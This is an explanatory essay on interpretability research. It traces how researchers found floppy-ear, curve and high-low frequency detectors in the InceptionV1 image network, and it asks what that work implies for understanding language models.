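# Dog-feature detectors in image networks as a guide to the insides of language models

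## How an image network recognises a dog, and what the comparison with language models claims

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and gives it a score for every category on a fixed list. A mostly Google team built the classifier InceptionV1, also named GoogLeNet, in 2014, and its list includes "Labrador retriever". When a photo of a Labrador goes in, some units in the middle of the network respond to the floppy ears, others respond to the snout or the fur, and the score for "Labrador retriever" goes up. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) built displays showing which units respond and how much each one contributes to the label. Chris Olah, then a researcher at Google, gave lay readers a shorter explanation in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* (2018): the network detects a floppy ear, which makes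 the labels Labrador and beagle more probable.

Examples like this are now used to explain mechanistic interpretability research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in this field study a trained network's internal numbers to work out how it arrives at its outputs. The argument is that if they can find an ear detector in an image network, they should be able to find a counterpart in a language model, and then follow the model's reasoning as they would trace the steps from ears and snout to "Labrador". Whether that works depends on how similar the two kinds of network are.

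### From pixels to "Labrador retriever"

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its smallest working part is the neuron. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. In InceptionV1 that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns every negative total into zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the neuron outputs

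activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, from a floppy-ear unit, a snout unit and a car-wheel unit, with weights 0.8, 1.0 and −1.2 and a bias of −0.5. A dog photo that gives ears 2.0, snout 1.5 and wheels 0 produces 1.6 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.6. A car photo that activates only the wheel unit, at 2.0, produces −2.9, which ReLU turns into 0. Anyone who knew what the three inputs stood for could guess from the weights that this neuron responds to dogs. Real neurons have hundreds of inputs or more, and those inputs are not labelled.

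Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of earlier ones. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes InceptionV1, which takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (about 150,000 numbers) and passes it through 22 layers with weights. The last layer outputs 1,000 scores, one per category, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Neurons in the early layers respond to edges, and those in successively later layers respond to textures and patterns, then to parts of objects and whole objects.

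An ear can appear anywhere in a photo, so learning a separate ear detector for each position would be wasteful. Image networks avoid this with convolution, which slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, from Stanford's CS231n lecture notes, calculates the saving for the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. That network's first layer has 290,400 neurons with 364 parameters each, which would total about 106 million if every neuron had its own. Because neurons that apply the same filter share their parameters, the layer needs only 34,944.

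A layer's activations form a block with three axes. Two give the position in the image, and the third gives the detector, or channel. One of InceptionV1's middle layers has 528 channels at 14 by 14 positions, or a little over 100,000 neurons. When people talk about "the floppy-ear neuron", they usually mean a channel, which is one detector applied at all 196 positions.

### Where the dog detectors come from

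InceptionV1 learned its ear detector in training, without anyone programming it. The network's designers chose the number of layers and the sizes of the filters, and training set the weights. Training runs labelled photos through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats over the whole collection many times. Szegedy and colleagues contrast their network, in which all filters are learned, with an earlier vision model whose filters were fixed in advance. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares neural networks with ordinary software, where a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Training a neural network goes from an objective to millions of numbers, with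 nothing like source code in between.

What a network learns depends heavily on its training photos, and InceptionV1's included an unusual number of dogs. They came from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, of which 120 are dog breeds. In 2012 the organisers had replaced 90 other classes with breeds to test fine distinctions. The official class list, ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, includes the Labrador retriever and the beagle among that year's additions, so a classifier trained on the 2011 classes would have had no Labrador score. Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate classes, and Szegedy and colleagues print a photo of each to show how hard such labelling is even for people.

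Dog breeds make up 12 per cent of the classes, so a unit that tells drooping ears from upright ones can reduce the error on dozens of classes at once. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, therefore find it unsurprising that the network devotes many neurons to dogs. But this is only a reason to expect dog-related units of some sort. Each training photo has a single class label, which names the breed but does not indicate that the animal has ears.

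Researchers attach a name like "ear detector" to a unit after the network is trained, as a hypothesis about what the unit does. The same unit might respond to any brown, curved edge next to fur, and the difference would be hard to notice in ordinary photos of dogs. Olah and colleagues raise a similar case: a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would have closely matching activations but still be different features. Their standard for a meaningful feature is that it "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", even if noisily. Olah's 2023 talk likens the pictures that researchers use to label units to variable names in a program. They are more helpful than "4c:447", but they don't settle what the unit does. To find out, researchers have to try to disprove the name by showing the unit ears without dogs and dogs without visible ears, inspecting the weights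 that feed it, and changing its activation to see whether the network's label for the image changes.

### The same description for a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones from a fixed vocabulary. Its basic training task is to predict the next token. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. This means it is also a classifier, with a far longer list of classes, and its "label" in training is the token that came next in the text. To write a reply, the program picks one of the probable tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. As in an image network, gradient descent sets the weights, and nobody specifies which concepts the model should form.

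Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. At the start, this list encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into scores for the next token.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention heads move information from one position to another. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a head can move information about Dallas to the position where the answer has to appear. The MLP layers contain the ordinary neurons and act on each position separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron much as one would in an image network, as a unit that outputs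 a single number after applying a non-linear function. The function in the model they study is smoother than ReLU, and its output can be negative.

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. One can therefore describe a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks quite tidy when described by its output but jumbled when described by its inputs.

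A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every token position, just as a convolutional network applies the same filter at every image position, so a language-model neuron corresponds to a whole channel in an image network. But Olah's 2023 talk also lists ways in which transformers are harder to understand. They have attention heads, which convolutional networks lack. All their layers add to one shared stream, so a neuron can act directly on layers far above it, and checking a few neighbours isn't enough to trace its connections. Transformers also seem to have much more superposition, which means they store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. It is also easy to see whether a picture contains an ear, while many of the properties that matter in text are less obvious.

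### Four claims in one comparison

The dog example involves at least four claims, which can be wrong independently of one another. In 2020, Olah and colleagues made versions of the first three about neural networks in general. They called these claims speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. The fourth claim comes from how people use the dog example.

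1. Units stand for nameable things. InceptionV1 has a channel for floppy ears. A language model should likewise contain something that responds to Texas, say, and to little else.

2. Weights combine parts into wholes. If a dog-head unit takes its input from units for eyes, snout and fur, the weights between them should make sense as instructions for assembling a dog head. In a language model, a person should be able to follow how "Texas" and "capital" together produce "Austin".

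3. The same features recur across models. A second image network, with a different design, should also develop the detectors that researchers found in the first, and a catalogue made for one language model should be of some use for the next.

4. Knowing the features explains decisions. The ear detector should be part of why the network answered "Labrador", and a feature in a language model should be part of why it gave a particular reply.

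The second claim depends on the first. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so nobody can read it as an instruction. They regard the third claim as less critical. Without it, researchers could still study a few important models one at a time and "hope they stop changing every year". Their own evidence for it in 2020 was, by their account, anecdotal. It concerned simple detectors, such as those for curves, and did not include the dog heads.

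The fourth claim is the one people outside the field care about, and the other three do not guarantee it, because a detector can respond strongly to a photo but hardly affect the label. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore estimates each unit's contribution, called its attribution, by multiplying the unit's activation by the rate at which the class score rises with that activation. This is an approximation. The article also notes that, besides the few units with large contributions, a long tail of channels each shift the result a little, and that going through them would take a person hours. Even if the network did detect floppy ears, that may be only a small part of why it labelled the photo a dog.

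### The comparison as Amodei tells it

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, presents research on language models as a continuation of research on image networks. Amodei uses cars as the example where others use dogs. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in image networks that detect wheels and others that detect cars, and they found that the car detector responds when wheel detectors fire below the body of the car. Anthropic began trying the same approach on language models in 2021. Some single neurons again matched words or concepts, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche". According to Amodei, a method called the sparse autoencoder solved this problem by looking for combinations of neurons instead of single ones. It found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude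 3 Sonnet, out of what Amodei suspects may be a billion or more. Amodei then describes circuits in which a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

Dallas and Texas play the same role here as wheels and windows do for the car, so the account makes the first two claims about language models almost in their original form. However, the wheel detector was a single neuron in the original network, while the "Texas" feature is a combination of neurons picked out by a second trained network, so finding one may not be the same sort of discovery. The account hardly mentions recurrence across models. Amodei presents explaining decisions mostly as a goal, since researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expects there are millions. He sees "a gap from abstract theory to practical value", but is willing to bet that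 interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years.

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 article with the dog heads, argued in October 2026 that researchers turned away from single neurons because they misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models are about as easy to understand as the ear detector was.

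## Finding the floppy-ear detector, 2009 to 2019

The ear detector counts as easy to understand because, by 2018, researchers had several ways to find out what a hidden unit (one between the network's input and its output) responds to. The oldest comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found one that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and at certain angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the equivalent for an image network. Researchers run a large collection of photos through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These photos are called the unit's dataset examples.

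Dataset examples are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a photo of a bird on a branch activates a unit, we can't tell from the photo whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. A floppy-ear detector is hard to identify for the same reason, because floppy ears nearly always appear with fur, eyes and the rest of a dog. The top nine examples can also show just one of several things that activate the unit. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face detector that responded to lions as well as people.

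### Which part of the photo matters

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a way to show what in a photo had activated a channel. They trained a network much like the 2012 contest winner on the ImageNet photos. To examine one activation, they ran a photo through the network, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, until they reached pixels. Max pooling, one of these operations, has no exact reverse because it shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest number in each small region and loses that number's position. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recorded the positions during the forward run and used them to put the numbers back during the backward run. The result looks like a fragment of the photo in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

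They did this for nine photos per channel. The nine photos for one channel seemed to have little in common until the projections showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. They found a channel for dog faces in the fourth layer and some channels for whole dogs in various poses in the fifth.

To check the projections, they moved a grey square across a photo of a Pomeranian. When the square covered the dog's face, the activity of the face channel fell, and so did the probability of "pomeranian". When it hid the face but left a ball visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel, so a strong response did not guarantee influence on the label.

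The deconvolution method needs a photo to start from, and it relies on a record of where the largest value was in each max-pooling region. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) tried it on a network without max pooling and got no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers.

### Making a picture from noise

Another approach does without photos. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, asked which of all possible input images would activate a given unit most, and treated this as an optimisation problem. They called the method activation maximisation, and it is now better known as feature visualization. It uses the same mathematics as training, but training adjusts the weights to suit the images, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

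1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the activation of the chosen unit, a(x), where x stands for all the pixels.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, this gives the rate at which the activation would rise if the pixel's value went up.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
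5. Repeat until the activation stops rising, or for a fixed number of steps.

Simply making an image more intense can raise a unit's activation, so Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average magnitude of their training images. They had trained small networks, without labels, on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. For each unit they started from nine different noise images, and they were surprised that most of these led to roughly the same picture. The pictures for some third-layer units resembled digits, and those for others showed corners. When they fed each finished picture back into the network, it activated mainly the unit it was made for. But when they moved to patches 20 pixels wide, different starting images no longer led to the same picture. They suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple.

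On full-sized photographs the plain version does fail. The procedure finds fine-grained static that activates the unit strongly and looks like nothing at all. Nguyen and colleagues show a patch of such noise that a network classified as a bell pepper. The remedy is to penalise images that look unnatural:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x* is the image with the highest value of the expression in brackets, R(x) measures how unnatural an image is, and λ sets how heavily that counts. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is large for static and small for smooth shapes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a patch of static has an activation of 9 and an R of 10, while a recognisable ear has 6 and 2. Without a penalty the static wins by 9 to 6. With λ at 0.5 the ear wins by 5 to 4. Each step now has two parts:

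new pixels = old pixels + ε₁ × (gradient of a) − ε₂ × (gradient of R)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small step sizes. The penalty has a cost, because sharp edges also involve large differences between neighbouring pixels, and a strong penalty blurs them along with the noise.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka made the method famous in *Inceptionism* (2015). Working at Google, they turned noise into pictures of bananas and other classes. The pictures for "dumbbell" all mistakenly included a muscular arm, perhaps because the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm. They also started from photos and amplified whatever an entire layer had detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each round made it more bird-like, until a detailed bird appeared. This second procedure, which became known as DeepDream, turned many shapes into animals because the network had trained mostly on animals. It gives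 an idea of how complex a layer's patterns are, but it doesn't isolate what any single unit responds to.

### Why the pictures need checking against photos

Two years later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published a picture for every channel in InceptionV1's nine main blocks, which researchers label mixed3a to mixed5b. Before each of 2,560 steps, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They did this instead of subtracting a penalty. Static that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place doesn't survive these changes, but an ear remains recognisable. They also built the image from waves of different frequencies, scaled so that fine detail wouldn't dominate.

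Nguyen and colleagues describe several methods that use a second trained network to produce much more realistic pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert objected that nobody can be sure which parts of such a picture come from the unit and which from the second network. If the second network had learned that ears belong on dogs, it might add a dog to an ear detector's picture.

The main advantage of optimisation over dataset examples is that it helps separate what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Its main weakness is that it usually produces one extreme example, which can mislead. The picture for unit 143 in mixed4a had two eyes and some downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several pictures at once, with an added term that favoured differences between them. Some of the new pictures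 had no eyes, and one had edges curving upwards, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. Photos that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, although one showed a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur.

The unit might have kept the wrong name without the extra pictures, and only the photos revealed the spoon. Photos also show what activates a unit weakly or moderately, which a picture of what activates it most can't. Some units have no simple name even when both methods are used. One unit in mixed4e responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and the researchers took such cases to suggest that single neurons may not be the right units to study.

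Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a picture optimised for one unit can activate its neighbours just as strongly, or even more. For instance, maximising the score for "hartebeest" also tends to raise the score for "impala", another antelope. A network with several ear detectors could easily have the same problem, since a picture of a drooping ear might show only what the detectors have in common.

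### Scoring units against labelled images

All these methods end with a person looking at pictures and choosing a name. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, usually pixel by pixel, and tested every channel against 1,197 concepts.

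For each channel, they first found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the collection. They then enlarged its activation map to the size of the image and marked the regions above that level. The score for a concept is the area where the marked regions and the human labels overlap, divided by the total area that either of them covers, added up over the images:

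score = (area in both) / (area in either)

If a channel marks 1,500 pixels, people have labelled 2,000 as "ear", and 700 are in both sets, the score is 700 divided by the 2,800 pixels in either set, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two equally large areas need to overlap by only about 8 per cent of each to reach it. They report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

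The researchers also had people check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of a network that recognised places, raters found 194 of 256 channels interpretable. For those channels, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, against 91 per cent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels. The method can only find concepts that are marked in its image collection, so if nobody had marked which ears droop, a channel for drooping ears would at best get the label "ear". The method also gives each channel only one label, although one channel in a version of InceptionV1 trained to recognise places responded to both horses and dogs.

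Bau and colleagues' most important experiment tested whether single channels are more meaningful than random mixtures of channels. An earlier study of image networks had found that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, calling a channel an "ear detector" would reveal little about how the network organises its information, because almost any mixture of channels could be given a name too. They replaced each of the 256 channels in that last layer with a random mixture of all of them, using a rotation that the next layer can undo exactly. The network's answers therefore stayed the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. In this layer, at least, training had lined up many concepts with individual channels, although nothing in the task required it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had a similar impression of InceptionV1,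 where random combinations often looked interpretable, but less often than single neurons did.

### The floppy-ear detectors in mixed4d

By layer mixed4d, channels respond to things as specific as one kind of animal snout. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* says that units that react to several unrelated things also start to appear here, and recommends checking them against photos. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this layer to compare two possible labels for one image. By then the team had a picture for every channel but, according to their own summary, no explanation of how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

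The team treats the layer's activations for one photo as a cube that can be sliced in different ways. A slice at one position holds everything the layer detected in that patch of the photo, and a slice along one channel shows where a single detector responded.

These numbers mean little on their own, even to experts, who would learn only that "neuron 538 fired a little bit". The team therefore sorted the activations at each position from strongest to weakest and put each channel's optimised picture next to its number. They call the result a semantic dictionary. In their photo of a puppy and a kitten, moving the cursor over the puppy brings up pictures that most people would describe as floppy ears, dog snouts or fur.

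The team advises against replacing the pictures with such descriptions. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them. Labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences, which may well be why the network has more than one, since it has to tell 120 breeds apart. People recognize other patterns but have no common name for them, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. The network may also have learned patterns that people have no word or concept for.

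Semantic dictionaries rely on each neuron meaning roughly the same thing in every image, and the team acknowledged that this might not hold. They had looked at the full range of photos that activate a neuron and tried to make varied pictures for it. They made these pictures without an image-generating network, so that whatever appeared in a picture was there because it activated the neuron. Many neurons had a consistent meaning, but others responded to mixtures such as cats and cars. The team thought an imperfect detector could still be useful, and that its mistakes could be interesting in themselves. They had also chosen a favourable network, InceptionV1, because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they didn't know why.

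### How much an ear adds to "Labrador retriever"

Those checks establish what activates a neuron. They don't show that the neuron affects the label, which is why the team added attribution. Older methods produced heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most, but a pixel's colour means little by itself. The team wanted to know how much it mattered that the network had detected a floppy ear. Adding up their estimate, activation times the gradient of the class score, over all positions gives the contribution of a whole channel. Suppose that one floppy-ear channel responds in two places in the photo of the puppy and the kitten. All the numbers here are made up:

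| Position | Activation | Gradient for "Labrador retriever" | Contribution to "Labrador retriever" | Gradient for "tiger cat" | Contribution to "tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.2 | −0.10 | −0.3 |
| Right ear | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| Whole channel | | | 1.8 | | −0.4 |

The channel raises the Labrador score by an estimated 1.8 and lowers the cat score by 0.4, so it favours the Labrador by 2.2. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so if the estimate were exact, turning the channel off would divide the ratio of the "Labrador retriever" probability to the "tiger cat" probability by about nine. A snout channel with a higher activation of 5.0 but a gradient of 0.05 would add only 0.25 to the Labrador score.

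Each layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, so such a table soon becomes unreadable. The team also used matrix factorisation, a standard technique for summarising large tables, to merge channels and positions that respond together into a few groups. This makes the explanation short enough to read, but it loses detail, and the groups must be computed again for every new photo.

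Recent research had found many attribution methods unreliable, and the team considered whether the whole idea of attribution might be flawed, because a network's output can depend on interactions between its parts. For example, suppose the Labrador score depends on a later unit that outputs max(0, ear + snout − 4), and that ear is 3 and snout is 2. The unit outputs 1. Its gradient with respect to each input is also 1, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives the ear a contribution of 3 and the snout 2, which adds up to five times the actual output. Removing the ear would lower the output only from 1 to 0. There is also no obvious way to divide the credit, because each input's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. If the ear is added first, it contributes 0 and the snout contributes 1, and adding the snout first reverses those numbers. The team calls this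 path-dependence.

They replied that the relationship between neighbouring layers is simple and essentially linear, so attribution there is reliable. Over longer distances, they had found attribution from high-level features to the output much more consistent than attribution back to the input pixels, and they didn't think path-dependence was the main problem. They also pointed out that their displays would work with any better attribution method. The mathematical argument about neighbouring layers doesn't cover the step from mixed4d to the label, which passes through several more layers. For that step they relied on their experience with the displays. A direct test would be to turn off the ear channels and see what happens to the label.

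### The activation atlas

Semantic dictionaries cover one photo at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of everything a layer of InceptionV1 can represent. They argued that looking through the channels one by one wouldn't provide it, because neurons rarely act alone. They compared this to looking at the 26 letters of the alphabet, which gives little idea of the words people make from them.

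The researchers ran a million training images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each, which gave them a million lists of several hundred numbers. A program called UMAP arranged these lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell and optimised a picture for each average. In mixed4a, the map has a vague area for mammals. In mixed4b, people and animals have separated. The animal heads in mixed4c are still fairly generic collections of eyes, noses and fur, and don't correspond to particular species. By mixed4e, the areas have split into many distinct peninsulas.

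The researchers also tested the atlas by using it to predict a mistake that they hadn't known the network made. In the part of the map associated with "great white shark", one picture looked like teeth and gums but also like the red stitching on a baseball. They predicted that adding a small baseball to a photo of a grey whale would make the network label it a shark, and it did. They then tested several such pairs of classes, trying ten patches for each pair on 1,000 images. The patches switched the label to the intended class in about two out of five images, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They had picked these pairs because the atlas suggested a weakness, and they warn that many other pairs reveal no such weakness.

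An atlas shows only combinations of channels that occur in the sampled images, and its layout can change with the settings of the mapping program. It also doesn't show how individual channels make up each combination, so it can't show how the network combines an ear and a snout into a dog's head.

In MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, the text of a WIRED article about the atlas, Olah says the network largely tells dog breeds apart by how floppy their ears are. This is a much stronger claim than that the network has a floppy-ear detector, because it makes ears the main thing separating more than 100 classes. The article gives no measurement to support it. It does quote Olah on a broader worry that often comes up in interpretability research, that "maybe you're fooling yourself" by settling for familiar concepts and easy explanations.

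## Tracing how a dog head is assembled, 2020

*Zoom In* (March 2020), by Olah and five co-authors at OpenAI, uses InceptionV1's weights to trace how the network combines parts such as eyes and a snout into a dog's head. Researchers had often inspected the weights of a network's first layer, because its inputs are pixels, which are easy to understand. Olah explains in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that they had seldom looked at later layers because a weight there connects one unlabelled neuron to another, and nobody can interpret it without first working out what both neurons respond to.

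The article's three claims, which Olah and colleagues named features, circuits and universality, correspond to the first three in the dog comparison. Features are the basic units of a network. Each is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and the simplest direction is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them, and the circuits the team studied often had fewer than a dozen features. Universality is the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

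The team held that people can study and understand both features and circuits rigorously. Most interpretability research at the time sought a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, and such explanations are hard to prove wrong. A claim about a small circuit is easier to test, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do.

In a convolutional network, the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, for instance five by five. The weight in the top left corner sets how much the later channel's activation changes when the earlier channel is active slightly above and to the left. If only the left half of the grid has large positive weights, the later channel responds when the earlier one has detected its feature on the left. The grids in *Zoom In* are slightly simplified. Many of InceptionV1's connections pass through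 a narrow intermediate layer with its own ReLU, and the paper ignores that ReLU and multiplies together the weights on either side of it.

### Seven tests for a curve detector

The team's most careful work was on curves, not dogs. Artificial curves are easy to draw, and the curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, so it is possible to follow every connection back to the image. Layer mixed3b has ten of these neurons, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, point out that "this neuron detects curves" can mean several things. It can mean that curves themselves activate the neuron, and not something that tends to accompany them. It can mean that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, or that it responds to nothing else. Evidence for one of these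 isn't necessarily evidence for the others, which is why *Zoom In* lists seven tests:

1. **Feature visualization.** Pictures optimised to activate the neurons always show curves, even when the procedure rewards variety. This counts against a neuron that responds to something else found near curves, and against one that responds equally strongly to two different things.

2. **Dataset examples.** The photos that activate a neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation, and those with moderate activations contain flatter or tilted ones. In the next layer, photos showed that a neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with odd responses at two other angles, was responding to the tops of cups and pans.

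3. **Synthetic examples.** Many of the photos that activate one of the curve detectors most are of clocks. A drawing of a bare curve rules out that the neuron needs the clock. Some simple drawings activated the neurons extremely strongly, up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photos, whereas straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect.

4. **Joint tuning.** When the researchers rotated a photo that activated one curve detector, its activation faded and that of the next detector rose. Ten unrelated detectors that merely looked alike in pictures wouldn't hand over in this way.

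5. **Implementation.** The incoming weights show what can activate the neuron. If it had a second function, there should be strong connections that have nothing to do with curves. The team saw no sign of any, though they couldn't explain many of the smaller weights.

6. **Use.** The outgoing weights lead to neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. A supposed curve detector that fed mainly into, say, neurons for colour would probably have the wrong name.

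7. **A handwritten replacement.** The researchers set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their own explanation, and compared its responses with the original's. This can rule out an explanation that sounds plausible but wouldn't work.

In the fifth test, the main inputs were simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the previous layer. The grid of weights connecting a simpler curve detector to a full one at the same orientation has large positive values along an arc, so the full detector adds up evidence for small pieces of curve at each point where the larger curve should pass. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. For a curve detector at another angle, the pattern rotates to match, so someone who understands one of the ten circuits understands most of the other nine.

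For the seventh test, the team wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the artificial curve detectors respond much like the natural ones to synthetic curves of various sizes and orientations. The handmade version has about 50,000 parameters and handles colour and texture less well. So the algorithm the researchers inferred from the weights does detect curves, although the original neurons must do something more.

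The results of the second test are less clear-cut than the list suggests. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a curve that suited the neuron 3b:379. Nearly all the images that activated the neuron strongly contained one. But strong activations are very rare. The neuron responds in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images with curves produced a weak response or none. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues weighted each image by its activation so that strong responses counted for more. Clear and imperfect curves then accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output, and the rest came from images that Cammarata had put in other groups.

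They put this down to labelling errors and noise. After staring at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. When the team visualised which earlier neurons had activated 3b:379, subtle curves appeared in many of the images he had labelled as having none. This explanation may be right, but the visualisations come from the network's own curve-related neurons, so they aren't a fully independent check on whether a photo contains a curve.

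The neurons are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing can shift their activations by several standard deviations. The ten neurons don't cover every orientation. Other neurons that respond to two orientations at once fill some of the gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes more curve features found with sparse autoencoders.

The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months. They thought this was less discouraging than it sounds, because a picture and some photos had shown them the basics at a glance. In the talk, Olah estimates that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. Most of those 3,000 must have been studied far less closely than the curve detectors.

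### A detector that the team didn't expect

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a feature that is harder to guess in advance than curve detectors, which suggests that researchers don't only find features they already have in mind. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond when one side of a patch has fine, dense detail and the other side is smooth or blurred. In a photo of a hummingbird in focus against a blurry background, they activate where the tiny head feathers meet the background.

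These neurons puzzled the team at first, but their weights follow a simple pattern. Most of the strongest inputs to all fifteen detectors come from the same two groups of neurons in the layer before, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. The detectors differ in how they arrange these inputs. One has positive weights from the fine-texture group on the left and negative weights on the right, with the signs reversed for the coarse-texture group. Detectors for other orientations have the same arrangement, rotated. When the researchers rotated artificial patterns, each detector responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

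In a photo, a change from sharp to blurred often marks the edge of an object, and the next layer, mixed3b, uses this change to help find edges. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Most respond much the same whichever side is blurred. For example, a neuron for vertical boundaries has positive weights from detectors that respond to fine detail on the left and from detectors that respond to fine detail on the right.

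The discovery was less surprising to neuroscientists who were looking for responses to blur. Entezari and Bair (2019) had shown an image network blurred shapes from an experiment on biological neurons. They found units that responded best to boundaries between regions of high and low blur, which sounds like much the same feature. The OpenAI team found the feature without a hypothesis about blur, and also explained how the network computes it.

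### Dogs that face left and dogs that face right

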